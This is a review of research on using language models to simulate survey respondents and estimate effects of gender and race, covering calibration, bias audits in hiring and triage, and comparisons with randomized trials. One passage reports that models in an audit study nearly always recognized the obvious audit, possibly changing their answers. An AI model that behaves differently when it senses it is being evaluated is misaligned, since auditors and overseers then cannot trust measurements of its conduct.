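Chatzi and colleagues applied their method to simulated census records that list age, sex, race, occupation, income and other details in a fixed order. To estimate the direct effect of sex on income, they changed the sex, kept the other details that came before income, and regenerated the income. For the total effect, they regenerated everything after the sex. Using Llama 3 8B, they found that most of the simulated men would have earned the same or less as women, and most of the simulated women the same or more as men, although the two groups had identical median incomes. The order of the details matters because education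 came after income and so could not mediate the effect of sex on income, although it does in real careers.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced a finished text, then use those numbers to regenerate the text with an altered model. When they edited a model's knowledge to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, one regenerated sentence also attributed the museum's founding to a pope and dated it two centuries earlier. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses numbers recovered in the same way to control how closely a new text resembles the original.

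Gender edits have similar side effects. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) shifted GPT-2 XL's representations from men's biographies towards women's and regenerated 250 biographies with the recovered random numbers. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases. When they guided the new text with the recorded profession instead of the individual tokens, the profession changed in only 4%. This second method suits a researcher who wants a direct effect with the profession held fixed, but it keeps the profession stable by design, so the 4% is not evidence that gender has little influence on profession in the model. The 40% needs a baseline, because an equally large shift unrelated to gender might also change some professions.

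### Letting the researcher draw the diagram

Another approach is to decide in advance what each variable may depend on. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho call the result a sequence-driven structural causal model. The researcher draws a causal diagram and writes a list of possible sentences for each variable. The language model then supplies the probabilities:

1. Start with the variables that have no causes in the diagram, and draw a sentence for each.
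2. For each later variable, show the language model only the sentences for its direct causes.
3. Calculate the model's probability for each sentence on the list, rescale these so that they add up to one, and draw a sentence.
4. To make the second version of a case, set the treatment by hand, keep every variable that it cannot influence, and draw the rest again.

Step 4 keeps the recorded background traits from changing with the treatment, as they can in user drift. The model may still fill in traits that are not in the diagram.

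Suppose a language model has learned the grant funder's success rates exactly. If the causal diagram has an arrow from gender to field, the prompt for the field includes the applicant's gender, and the simulation gives the total effect of 13 points. Without the arrow, the same model gives 3 points. The researcher therefore has to know whether gender affects applicants' choice of field.

The diagram can even be absurd. In one example, Bynum and Cho let a decision to go to the gym influence the weather, and GPT-2 produced data that fitted the diagram. The counterfactuals are true of the language model combined with the assumed diagram, but they are true of the world only if the diagram is right and the model's probabilities match the real effect of each cause. A model trained on observational text may get those effects wrong even if the diagram is right, as it would if unrecorded interviews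 explained the funder's 3-point gap.

Bynum and Cho also had two models simulate decisions about breast cancer treatment. The simulation had 14 variables, each phrased in ten ways because small changes in wording can alter the probabilities. The treatment variable was a higher level of PD-L1, a protein found on some tumours, and the outcome was the probability of choosing a particular drug plan. The average effect was about zero with GPT-2, but with Llama-3-8b a higher level always made the plan more likely. Both models used the same diagram, so at least one of them misrepresents how doctors decide.

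## Are the model's probabilities right for each group?

In the breast cancer simulation, two language models followed the same causal diagram but gave different effect estimates because they assigned different probabilities to the same decisions. No matter how a researcher changes an attribute, the estimate depends on the model's probabilities matching real frequencies. This match is called calibration, and a model can be calibrated overall but not for a particular group.

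### Levels, gaps and effects

A model is calibrated for levels if its probabilities come true at the stated rate. Of all the proposals to which it gives a 30% chance of funding, 30% win funding. It is calibrated for a group a if the same holds within the group. With f for the model's prediction, this means that for every probability p,

P(Y = 1 | f = p, A = a) = p.

A model is calibrated for a gap if the difference between its average predictions for two groups equals the real difference between their average outcomes. It is calibrated for an effect if changing the attribute shifts its average prediction by as much as it would shift the real average outcome.

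Suppose a researcher fits four models to the funder's records, each with different information, and each predicts as well as its information allows:

| Information in the input | Average prediction, men | Average prediction, women | Gap | Change when the gender label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Field | 33.9% | 23.1% | 10.8 | 0 |
| Gender | 35% | 22% | 13 | 13 |
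| Field and gender | 35% | 22% | 13 | 3 |
| True values | 35% | 22% | 13 | 3 |

All four models are perfectly calibrated overall. The model given only the field assigns 39.25% to every proposal in field X, and 39.25% of those proposals succeed. But it understates the gap between men and women by about 2 points and misses the effect of the name. The model given only the gender is calibrated for each group and matches the gap, but it overstates the effect of the name by 10 points.

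As with the simulated shoppers' demand, subtracting one level from another adds up errors in opposite directions. Errors in the same direction cancel, so a model can be wrong about both levels but right about the gap.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found miscalibration by race when language models estimated the chance that people in American census data earned more than $50,000. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people lower scores than Asian or White people whose real chance was the same. Some models not trained to follow instructions made the opposite error.

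### Do language models know the real frequencies?

For a general language model, the nearest equivalent to checking a fitted model against its records is comparing its answers with large surveys. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (November 2025) did this with ten American datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use and crime. Each of its 169 tasks is a question about how an outcome varies with one to five traits, such as age, sex or race.

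They asked the questions in two ways. In the first, they asked about a person, for example whether someone aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". If these were 0.01 and 0.03, the model's estimate would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. In the second, they asked for the probability itself and offered ranges such as 0–5% as answers.

A score of 100 meant that the model's frequencies were as close to the survey's as sampling error allows, and 0 meant they were no better than a guess made without knowledge of the population. With the first kind of question, the best models averaged 22 on tasks with one trait and 17 on tasks with several. Asking for the probability raised the scores to 41 and 33.

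On 63 of the tasks with several traits, the researchers also scored a rule that gives everyone the national average, whatever their sex, race or income. The rule scored 46, higher than any of the models. So someone who knew the national averages would have done better to assume that all groups were the same than to ask a model how they differed. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on eleven tasks where it had scored 0. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the strongest models tested, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

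Fine-tuning on the right population improved scores on only some tasks. The researchers drew 2,500 people at random from each of two surveys, one on drug use and one on health, and had a language model write a short story about each person that mentioned all their survey answers. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to predict the text of the stories. On the drug survey, when asked for probabilities, Llama improved on six of the ten tasks with one trait and Mistral on three. Both still scored 0 on all 33 tasks with several traits. On the health survey, the results were mixed, and some scores fell.

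The researchers call this evidence preliminary. With 2,500 stories, there are few people for each combination of age, sex, race and education. Most words in a story have nothing to do with the survey answers, so a model can get better at predicting the text without learning the frequencies. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to predict the wage. A researcher who instead continues a language model's training on raw records should check the frequencies afterwards.

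### Training a model to be harmless

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use examples and ratings of good answers to train it to be helpful and harmless. This second stage, called post-training, discourages answers that disparage or disadvantage people because of their race or gender, so the model may respond to mentions of race or gender in a way that nobody in the original records did.

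The effect on factual questions seems small. In the survey tasks, most models did slightly worse when a question involved sex or race, and those questions may simply be harder. The effect on decisions is larger. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 answer 9,450 yes-or-no questions. These covered 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups.

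Claude was more likely to approve women, non-binary people and people who were not white than it was to approve a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to approve people over 60. The differences by race were smaller when a name suggested the person's race than when the question stated it. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination, removed most of the differences. These prompts don't change how banks or parole boards behave, so the differences came from the model and its instructions.

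*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models with their versions from before post-training. Each model chose between two résumés that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, for jobs in 177 occupations. Post-training raised women's advantage in the odds of selection from about 3% to 13%, Black candidates' advantage from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%.

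The earlier versions also almost ignored qualifications, so they are not a better guide to employers' decisions. Post-training made the weight on each qualification three to five times as large, so part of the growth in the demographic effects came from the models responding more to the résumés in general.

The researchers also compared 20 post-trained models with a summary of 169 experiments in which people sent fictitious applications to real employers:

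| | Employers' positive responses | Models' selections |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models got the direction wrong for race and the size wrong for gender and disability. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the employers judged single applications while the models chose between two. This difference is unlikely to explain why the models got the direction wrong for race.

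Gao and colleagues found a similar change over time for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured Black names by 3 points, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 showed no clear racial gap.

### Changing one word in a patient's file

Emergency departments provide a similar comparison. Nurses in most American departments score each arriving patient on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven departments. Among patients with chest pain, nurses rated Black patients as slightly less urgent on average than White patients (2.62 against 2.55). The gap was larger for falls (3.11 against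 2.91) and absent for shortness of breath.

These gaps between groups may differ from the effect of race on the nurses. The White patients were older (median age 56 versus 41), and older patients tended to get more urgent scores. Among patients under 50, the gap for falls was half as large, but the gap for chest pain was almost unchanged.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the word for the patient's race. They gave each version to a team of five copies of a language model, which answered separately, discussed the case and settled on an urgency score. They tried five models and four ways of organizing the discussion. In all 20 combinations, the versions describing the patient as Black got more urgent scores on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. The largest difference is about the size of the nurses' gap for chest pain, but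 in the opposite direction.

The 20 combinations share the same cases, so their results are not independent. Still, the difference had the same sign in 57 of 60 runs and was zero in the other three, and a harmless rewording should not favour one race so consistently.

Comparing the models' accuracy by group would not have revealed the effect, because the average distance between the models' scores and those recorded in the hospital differed by at most 0.034 of a level between Black and White versions. Instructions to be fair didn't remove the effect. Deleting the race words before the team's final decision didn't remove it either, because the scores from the earlier discussion already reflected those words. When the researchers asked every copy of the model to correct its own bias, the effect grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

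In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase about race, insurance or some other circumstance to children's emergency cases and compared the models' urgency scores with and without it. The share of scores that changed ranged from 5% to 41% across the models, but many of the changes had little to do with which group the phrase named. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding "White" changed 15.9% of scores and "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%. The share of scores that became less urgent exceeded the share that became more urgent by 1.7 points for White children and 2.0 points for Black children, a difference of only 0.3 points.

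The most stable model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on nurses' scores. Its stability is useful in a hospital, but it doesn't show that race didn't influence the nurses' scores, since a model can learn those scores well while ignoring the race label.

Research on pain treatment shows that models can have no detectable difference between groups and still disagree widely about how likely a patient is to receive a given treatment. In one study of an emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. Studies have also found that Black and Hispanic patients get less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, described the same patients to 17 models, varying the patients' race and sex. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons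 in their main study showed a difference. However, the share of responses that gave a White man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

A given group of doctors has only one average prescribing rate, so the models cannot all be describing the same doctors. The equal ratings also don't show that doctors treat patients equally. They fit the records of unequal treatment badly, and a researcher who used them to estimate doctors' behaviour would wrongly conclude that there was no disparity. Young and Matthews also stress that their opioid estimates are imprecise. In a smaller study of four models, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

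Audits that change only a demographic word in a prompt correctly measure how the model responds, but they are not evidence about how employers, doctors or judges behave.

Even a result about the model itself can depend on how the question is asked. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, with applications that differed only in the name. The models nearly always recognized an obvious audit, which may have affected their answers. When the models compared applicants side by side, being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference.

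### Simulated groups that are too uniform

Models also make errors about groups when they simulate people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real and simulated answers to American survey questions. On gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% among simulated ones. On confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% among simulated ones.

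This can happen even when the model gets the gap between groups right. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally common and average 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 3, the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so politics explains 10% of the total variance. Now suppose simulated people have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.75 within each group. The variance within groups falls to about 0.56, and politics explains 64%. A researcher who reports the gap in overall standard deviations, as many do, would get 1.6 instead of 0.63.

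Simulated survey answers can also show the wrong differences between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and others in which simulated answers came close to survey averages, but the relationships between people's traits and their answers often differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research finding that language models are better at describing how a group's answers are distributed than at producing them one simulated person at a time. In the survey tasks, the models also scored higher when asked for a probability. Asking the model what share of women would agree may therefore work better than simulating 100 women. The model's description can still be a stereotype, so researchers need real data to check it.

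### Records from another period

A model can be well calibrated for the period its records cover but wrong about the present. Suppose women in the grant example begin to apply equally to both fields, while reviewers behave as before. Women's success rate rises from 22% to 27%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. A model that uses the field and the name remains correct, because the success rates within each field haven't changed. A model that uses only gender still predicts 22% for women.

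If reviewers stop penalizing women's names, neither model is right. The model with the field still estimates a 3-point effect that no longer exists, and the old records contain no evidence of the error. A general language model's training text also mixes many periods, so its answer may not be accurate for any of them.

Newer data from the same source can show how much of what a model learned carries over. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a model fine-tuned on an earlier round of a survey to predict answers to new questions. The model could rank the questions by how much people would disagree, but it underestimated the disagreement. For three of the four characteristics tested, it also correctly predicted which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction. Some predicted levels were far off, though. The simulated respondents reported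 walking a few times a week on average, while the real respondents reported walking a few times a month.

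## How close do simulated effects come to randomized experiments?

To test whether a model correctly predicts how much a change would affect people's answers, a researcher can repeat a randomized experiment on simulated people and check whether it gives the same effect as it did on real people. Comparing simulated answers with a survey shows only whether the model describes a group correctly at one moment.

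### Strong correlations

The best-known comparison, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), covered 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. The results were encouraging. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

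Nature published a later version in 2026. In a commentary on it, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Forecasts that combined GPT-4's predictions with people's were more accurate than either alone.

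In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 also did well at forecasting the results of a large experimental study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. One model's accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

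Simulations seem less reliable at predicting when an effect will be larger or smaller. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In the grant example, an interaction would mean that the penalty for a woman's name was larger in one field than in the other.

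Accuracy also depends on the topic. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but found it harder to predict those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which matter most for estimating the effect of a protected attribute.

### How a high correlation can hide errors

A correlation shows whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. It stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to each. Suppose four treatments have these effects, in percentage points:

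| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 | Treatment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction A (double the real effect) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Prediction B (double the real effect, plus 3) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Both sets of predictions have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real effects. Prediction A gets the direction of every effect right, but it misstates the size of every non-zero effect. Someone relying on prediction B would use treatment 1, which does harm.

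A correlation computed across many studies can hide errors within each one. Suppose the two treatments in one study have effects of 1 and 2 points, and the two in another have effects of 11 and 12. A model that predicts 2 and 1 for the first study and 12 and 11 for the second has a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, because it correctly predicts larger effects in the second study. But a researcher who relied on it would pick the worse treatment in both studies. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

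Overstated effects also lead to experiments that are too small. Suppose a simulation predicts that removing names from applications would raise women's success rate by 4 percentage points, but the real effect is 2 points. The number of participants needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who trusts the simulation will recruit about a quarter of the people they need. An experiment designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect has about a 29% chance of detecting the real one.

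Researchers sometimes check only the direction of an effect. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. In one, people chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives lost or lives saved. When simulated participants decided alone, their results matched the human results in direction and statistical significance in all three experiments. When participants discussed the decision in groups, the direction matched in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would match at least five of the six directions 11% of the time.

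Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar result for a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. They wrote a prompt representing each human participant and analysed the models' answers in the same way as the human ones. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but they differed in how large the effects were and in which kinds of people showed larger effects.

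### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Researchers can't check a simulated effect before running the experiment, so many check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether that is a good substitute. It uses an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as a message about the scientific consensus or a task of writing a letter to future generations. The three outcomes, all converted to 100-point scales, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants' work could lead to the planting of up to eight trees.

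Li and Ji described each participant to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The descriptions included age, gender, education, household possessions and political views, followed by the text of any intervention the person had received. The researchers compared the models with two kinds of regression, which they fitted to participants' real answers. They also tried two more elaborate prompts. One showed the model the answers of six similar people, and the other asked it to work out the person's values and beliefs first. The average errors, in points, were:

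| | Error in individual answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, with six similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 | Larger than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models, reasoning about values first | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

With the basic prompt, the models' errors in individual answers were only 7% larger than the regressions', but their errors in effects were about twice as large. Adding six similar people's answers to the prompt made the individual answers more realistic but the estimated effects less accurate. For the tree-planting task, Claude's average error in the effect rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. This is surprising because the examples came from people in the same experimental condition, so the prompts included real answers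 to each intervention.

A model's accuracy on individual answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on effects, because people differ much more from each other than an intervention changes them. Suppose answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a message raises the average by 2 points. A model that predicts the correct average for everyone in each condition will miss individual answers by 23.9 points on average. A model that is right about the control group but predicts a 12-point rise, six times the true effect, will miss by 24.6 points on average, only 3% more.

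The regressions had one advantage over the language models. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to the real answers in each condition, so the regressions could capture the effect of each intervention, but they could not forecast the effect of a new one. The real effects are also noisy, because 62 countries and 12 conditions leave only about 80 people per condition in each country, so some of the error in every row of the table comes from the human data.

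Analyses other than the regressions also show that realistic answers are a poor guide to accurate effects. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal ranked in the top ten for accuracy on both answers and effects. Two further climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship.

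One possible cause is that the models link attitudes too closely to behaviour. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 when the prompt included six similar people's answers, and 0.75 when the model reasoned about values first. A simulation like this may predict that a message that changes people's opinions will also get them to act, even when it won't.

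The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The prompt that produced the strongest link between attitudes and behaviour also gave the smallest errors in the effects. Telling the model to judge attitudes and behaviour separately increased the error in the effect on tree planting by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions that Li and Ji tested.

A test with altered messages gives stronger evidence that the model does not capture how messages affect behaviour. When the researchers reversed an intervention's argument, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. For the message about scientific consensus, reversing the argument lowered the tree-planting prediction by 1.3 points, while merely removing the persuasive parts raised it by 3.5.

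All three models are small and cheap, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. Li and Ji acknowledge that larger, newer or fine-tuned models might do better. No one appears to have repeated the test with the strongest models of 2026.

In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model's labels more accurate and still introduce a false effect. Experts and models labelled 1,265 news articles as left, centre or right. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on such labels raised its accuracy score from 50 to 72 out of 100. But in the fine-tuned model's labels, an article's tone towards three groups of topics, such as social issues, had a statistically significant effect on its perceived politics, while the experts' labels showed no significant effect. The model with the most accurate labels also had the most effects that the experts' labels didn't show.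 The study estimates these effects from observational data, and they are small, at most about 2% of the distance between two neighbouring labels.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with two trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. Both trials recorded what people did and checked the results against official records. In Ghana, 3,075 people in 234 villages watched a short video with a placebo message, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated. In Sweden, 8,286 adults were assigned to a control group or to one of five treatments, including a payment of about $24 and an information quiz.

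The researchers set aside 60% of each trial as the benchmark. They then forecast its results with four open models, two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, prepared in four ways:

1. As released by their developers.
2. After fine-tuning on a corpus of eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, with 87,680 records in total.
3. After fine-tuning on a pilot, a random fifth of the trial itself.
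4. After fine-tuning on the corpus and then on the pilot.

They also used GPT-4o as released. The table shows the range of predictions across models for one treatment in each country, and the typical error over all the treatments in a trial (the square root of the average squared error). All figures are in percentage points:

| | Payment, Sweden | $3 offer, Ghana | Typical error, Sweden | Typical error, Ghana |
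|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect in the benchmark | 4.7 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Corpus | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Corpus, then pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| Pilot's own estimate, no language model | 2.6 | 22.4 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
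| Forecast of no effect | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Without the pilot, the forecasts were erratic. The released models also misjudged the share of people who got vaccinated by as much as 75 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the corpus did not solve the problem. The corpus was a poor source of information about payments, with only two cash incentives that had a measured effect on behaviour. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error distorted the other. The wording of a treatment explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions for three of the four corpus-tuned models, while in the real data the treatment explained 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated.

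Fine-tuning on the pilot made the models look much better, with more than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates in each trial as close to the real ones as chance variation allows. But the models had mostly reproduced the pilot's results, including its errors. In Sweden, the payment raised vaccination by 1.6 points in the pilot's raw data and 4.7 points in the benchmark, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana, the prompts named each person's village, and the models learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, which was of little use in other villages.

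In Sweden, a forecast of no effect was as accurate as the best of the pilot-tuned models and more accurate than the other three. Chance variation in the benchmark alone could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so these trials are too small to show whether a pilot-tuned model has learned anything about the effects. They are large enough to show that most of the models not tuned on pilot data did badly.

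Fine-tuning on human answers was much more useful in Gui and Toubia's study of prices, probably because their data included reactions to many randomly chosen prices for many products. A model can learn from such data how answers change with price, whereas each experiment in the vaccination corpus offers only one or a few comparisons. Batistoni and colleagues suggest building a corpus around interventions and their measured effects, so that a model can learn to connect the two.

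In Sweden, combining the models' predictions with a small human sample, and correcting for the models' errors, was as useful as adding up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. Most of the benefit came from four questions about people's attitudes to vaccination, and a simple regression on those questions came within 3 percentage points of the best model for every treatment. In Ghana, there was no reliable benefit. Spreading the same number of participants over more villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%, far more than any model did.

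### Results the model may have read

A model can predict an experiment correctly because its training data included the results. In the vaccination study, GPT-4o predicted that the Swedish payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 points, matching the published paper rather than the benchmark sample, where the effect was 4.7 points. The larger Qwen3 model had the smallest errors in Ghana before it was given any data from the trial, and was the only released model to put the Ghanaian treatments in the published order. The developers trained both models after the trials had been published, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check whether it included the results.

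These successes are suspicious, but they don't prove that the models memorized the results. GPT-4o also predicted a 5.7-point rise from another Swedish treatment that raised vaccination by only 0.1 points in the benchmark, so it can't have memorized the whole paper accurately. Batistoni and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data for passages from both papers. They found the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one, yet OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish results. A search for exact passages can miss a news report that describes the results in other words.

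The safest way to rule out memorized results is to record the model's predictions before the experiment takes place. The next best is to use experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. In the archive of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's correlations remained high for such studies, so memorization can't account for its success. But a new experiment often tests a familiar idea. The epidemic question in Zhu and colleagues' simulation tests whether people take more risks to avoid losses, and a model trained on text about that theory may predict the result even if its training data didn't include the experiment. That is a legitimate way to make a forecast, but it won't help with a new kind of treatment.

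*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how many real observations a conventional machine-learning model needs to predict as accurately as a prompted language model. It uses open language models with documented end dates for their training data, which reduces the risk of leaked results. In the 2021 round of the American panel survey that Vafa and colleagues used for the wage gap, the conventional model needed about 600 observations to match the language model on home ownership, but only about 20 on hourly wages. A prompted model therefore seems a weak starting point for estimating a gender wage gap, although a model that predicts individual wages badly could still get the average gap right.

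### Matched applications as a benchmark

The best randomized evidence about protected attributes comes from experiments that send employers matched applications under different names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applications with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to Gao and colleagues. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points, twice the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters later found.

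No study appears to have asked a language model to forecast the gap in such an experiment and compared the forecast with the result. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide on the application. The resulting gap is an effect on the model's output, and it doesn't show what the models would predict if asked how often employers call each applicant back.

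The models' decisions are also an unstable substitute for employers' decisions. Young and Matthews review several audits that change only names. In one, models gave worse advice to people with names associated with racial minorities and women across 42 prompt templates. In another, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests.

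Leakage is a particular problem here because the Bertrand and Mullainathan experiment is famous, and the paper's title includes the names Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. Gao and colleagues took their names from the lists in the two published experiments. GPT-3.5-turbo may have favoured White names because its training data reflected how employers behave, because that data included descriptions of these experiments, or for some unrelated reason. A newer model may associate the same names with discrimination tests and therefore avoid favouring White applicants. Using names that have not appeared in any published experiment would reduce this risk.

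A forecast would also have to be very accurate to be useful. With about 83,000 applications, the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters measured its gap with a standard error of at most about 0.35 points, if we ignore that many applications went to the same companies. A forecast of no discrimination would be wrong by only 1.6 points. The language models in the climate study were wrong about effects by 5 to 9 points on average, and most of the released models in the vaccination study did no better. The errors might be smaller for hiring, where the outcome and the treatment are simpler. But a simulation with errors of even 2 points could not reliably distinguish employers who discriminate as much as these did from employers who don't discriminate.

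## Can a small human sample correct the simulation?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that a simulation that matches human results in a few studies may still make systematic errors in the next one, even if it is similar. It notes that when Cui and colleagues replicated psychology experiments with language models, the models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Researchers can instead collect some human outcomes within the study itself, measure the model's errors on them, and use those errors to correct the estimate.

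### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. The researcher has a large set of N cases with predictions only, and a small set of n cases with both predictions and real outcomes. With f for the model, X̃ for the cases in the large set and X for those in the small one, the estimated average outcome is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ ].

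Suppose a model predicts the chance of funding for 10,000 proposals, and the predictions average 0.40. For another 400 proposals whose funding decisions are known, the predictions average 0.42, but the actual funding rate is 0.33, so the model overestimates by 0.09 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31.

The 400 decisions alone would give 0.33. The corrected figure is lower because the average prediction for the 400 proposals is 0.02 higher than for the 10,000, which suggests the small sample happens to contain slightly too many strong proposals.

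The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. Both sets come from the same population, so the predictions have the same expected average in each, and the two averages cancel, leaving the expected average of the real outcomes. A model that predicts 90% for every proposal gives 0.90 − (0.90 − 0.33) = 0.33, the same as the human data alone. The estimate can be biased if the 400 proposals come from a different year or funder than the rest, or if the model learned from their outcomes.

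### When the predictions help

Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise. The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much the errors f − Y vary, and these can vary more than the outcomes do. Suppose that the predictions in the example have a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are then:

| | Correlation of 0.2 between predictions and outcomes | Correlation of 0.6 |
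|---|---|---|
| Human decisions only | ±4.6 | ±4.6 |
| Full correction | ±5.0 | ±3.7 |
| Correction with a tuned weight | ±4.5 | ±3.7 |

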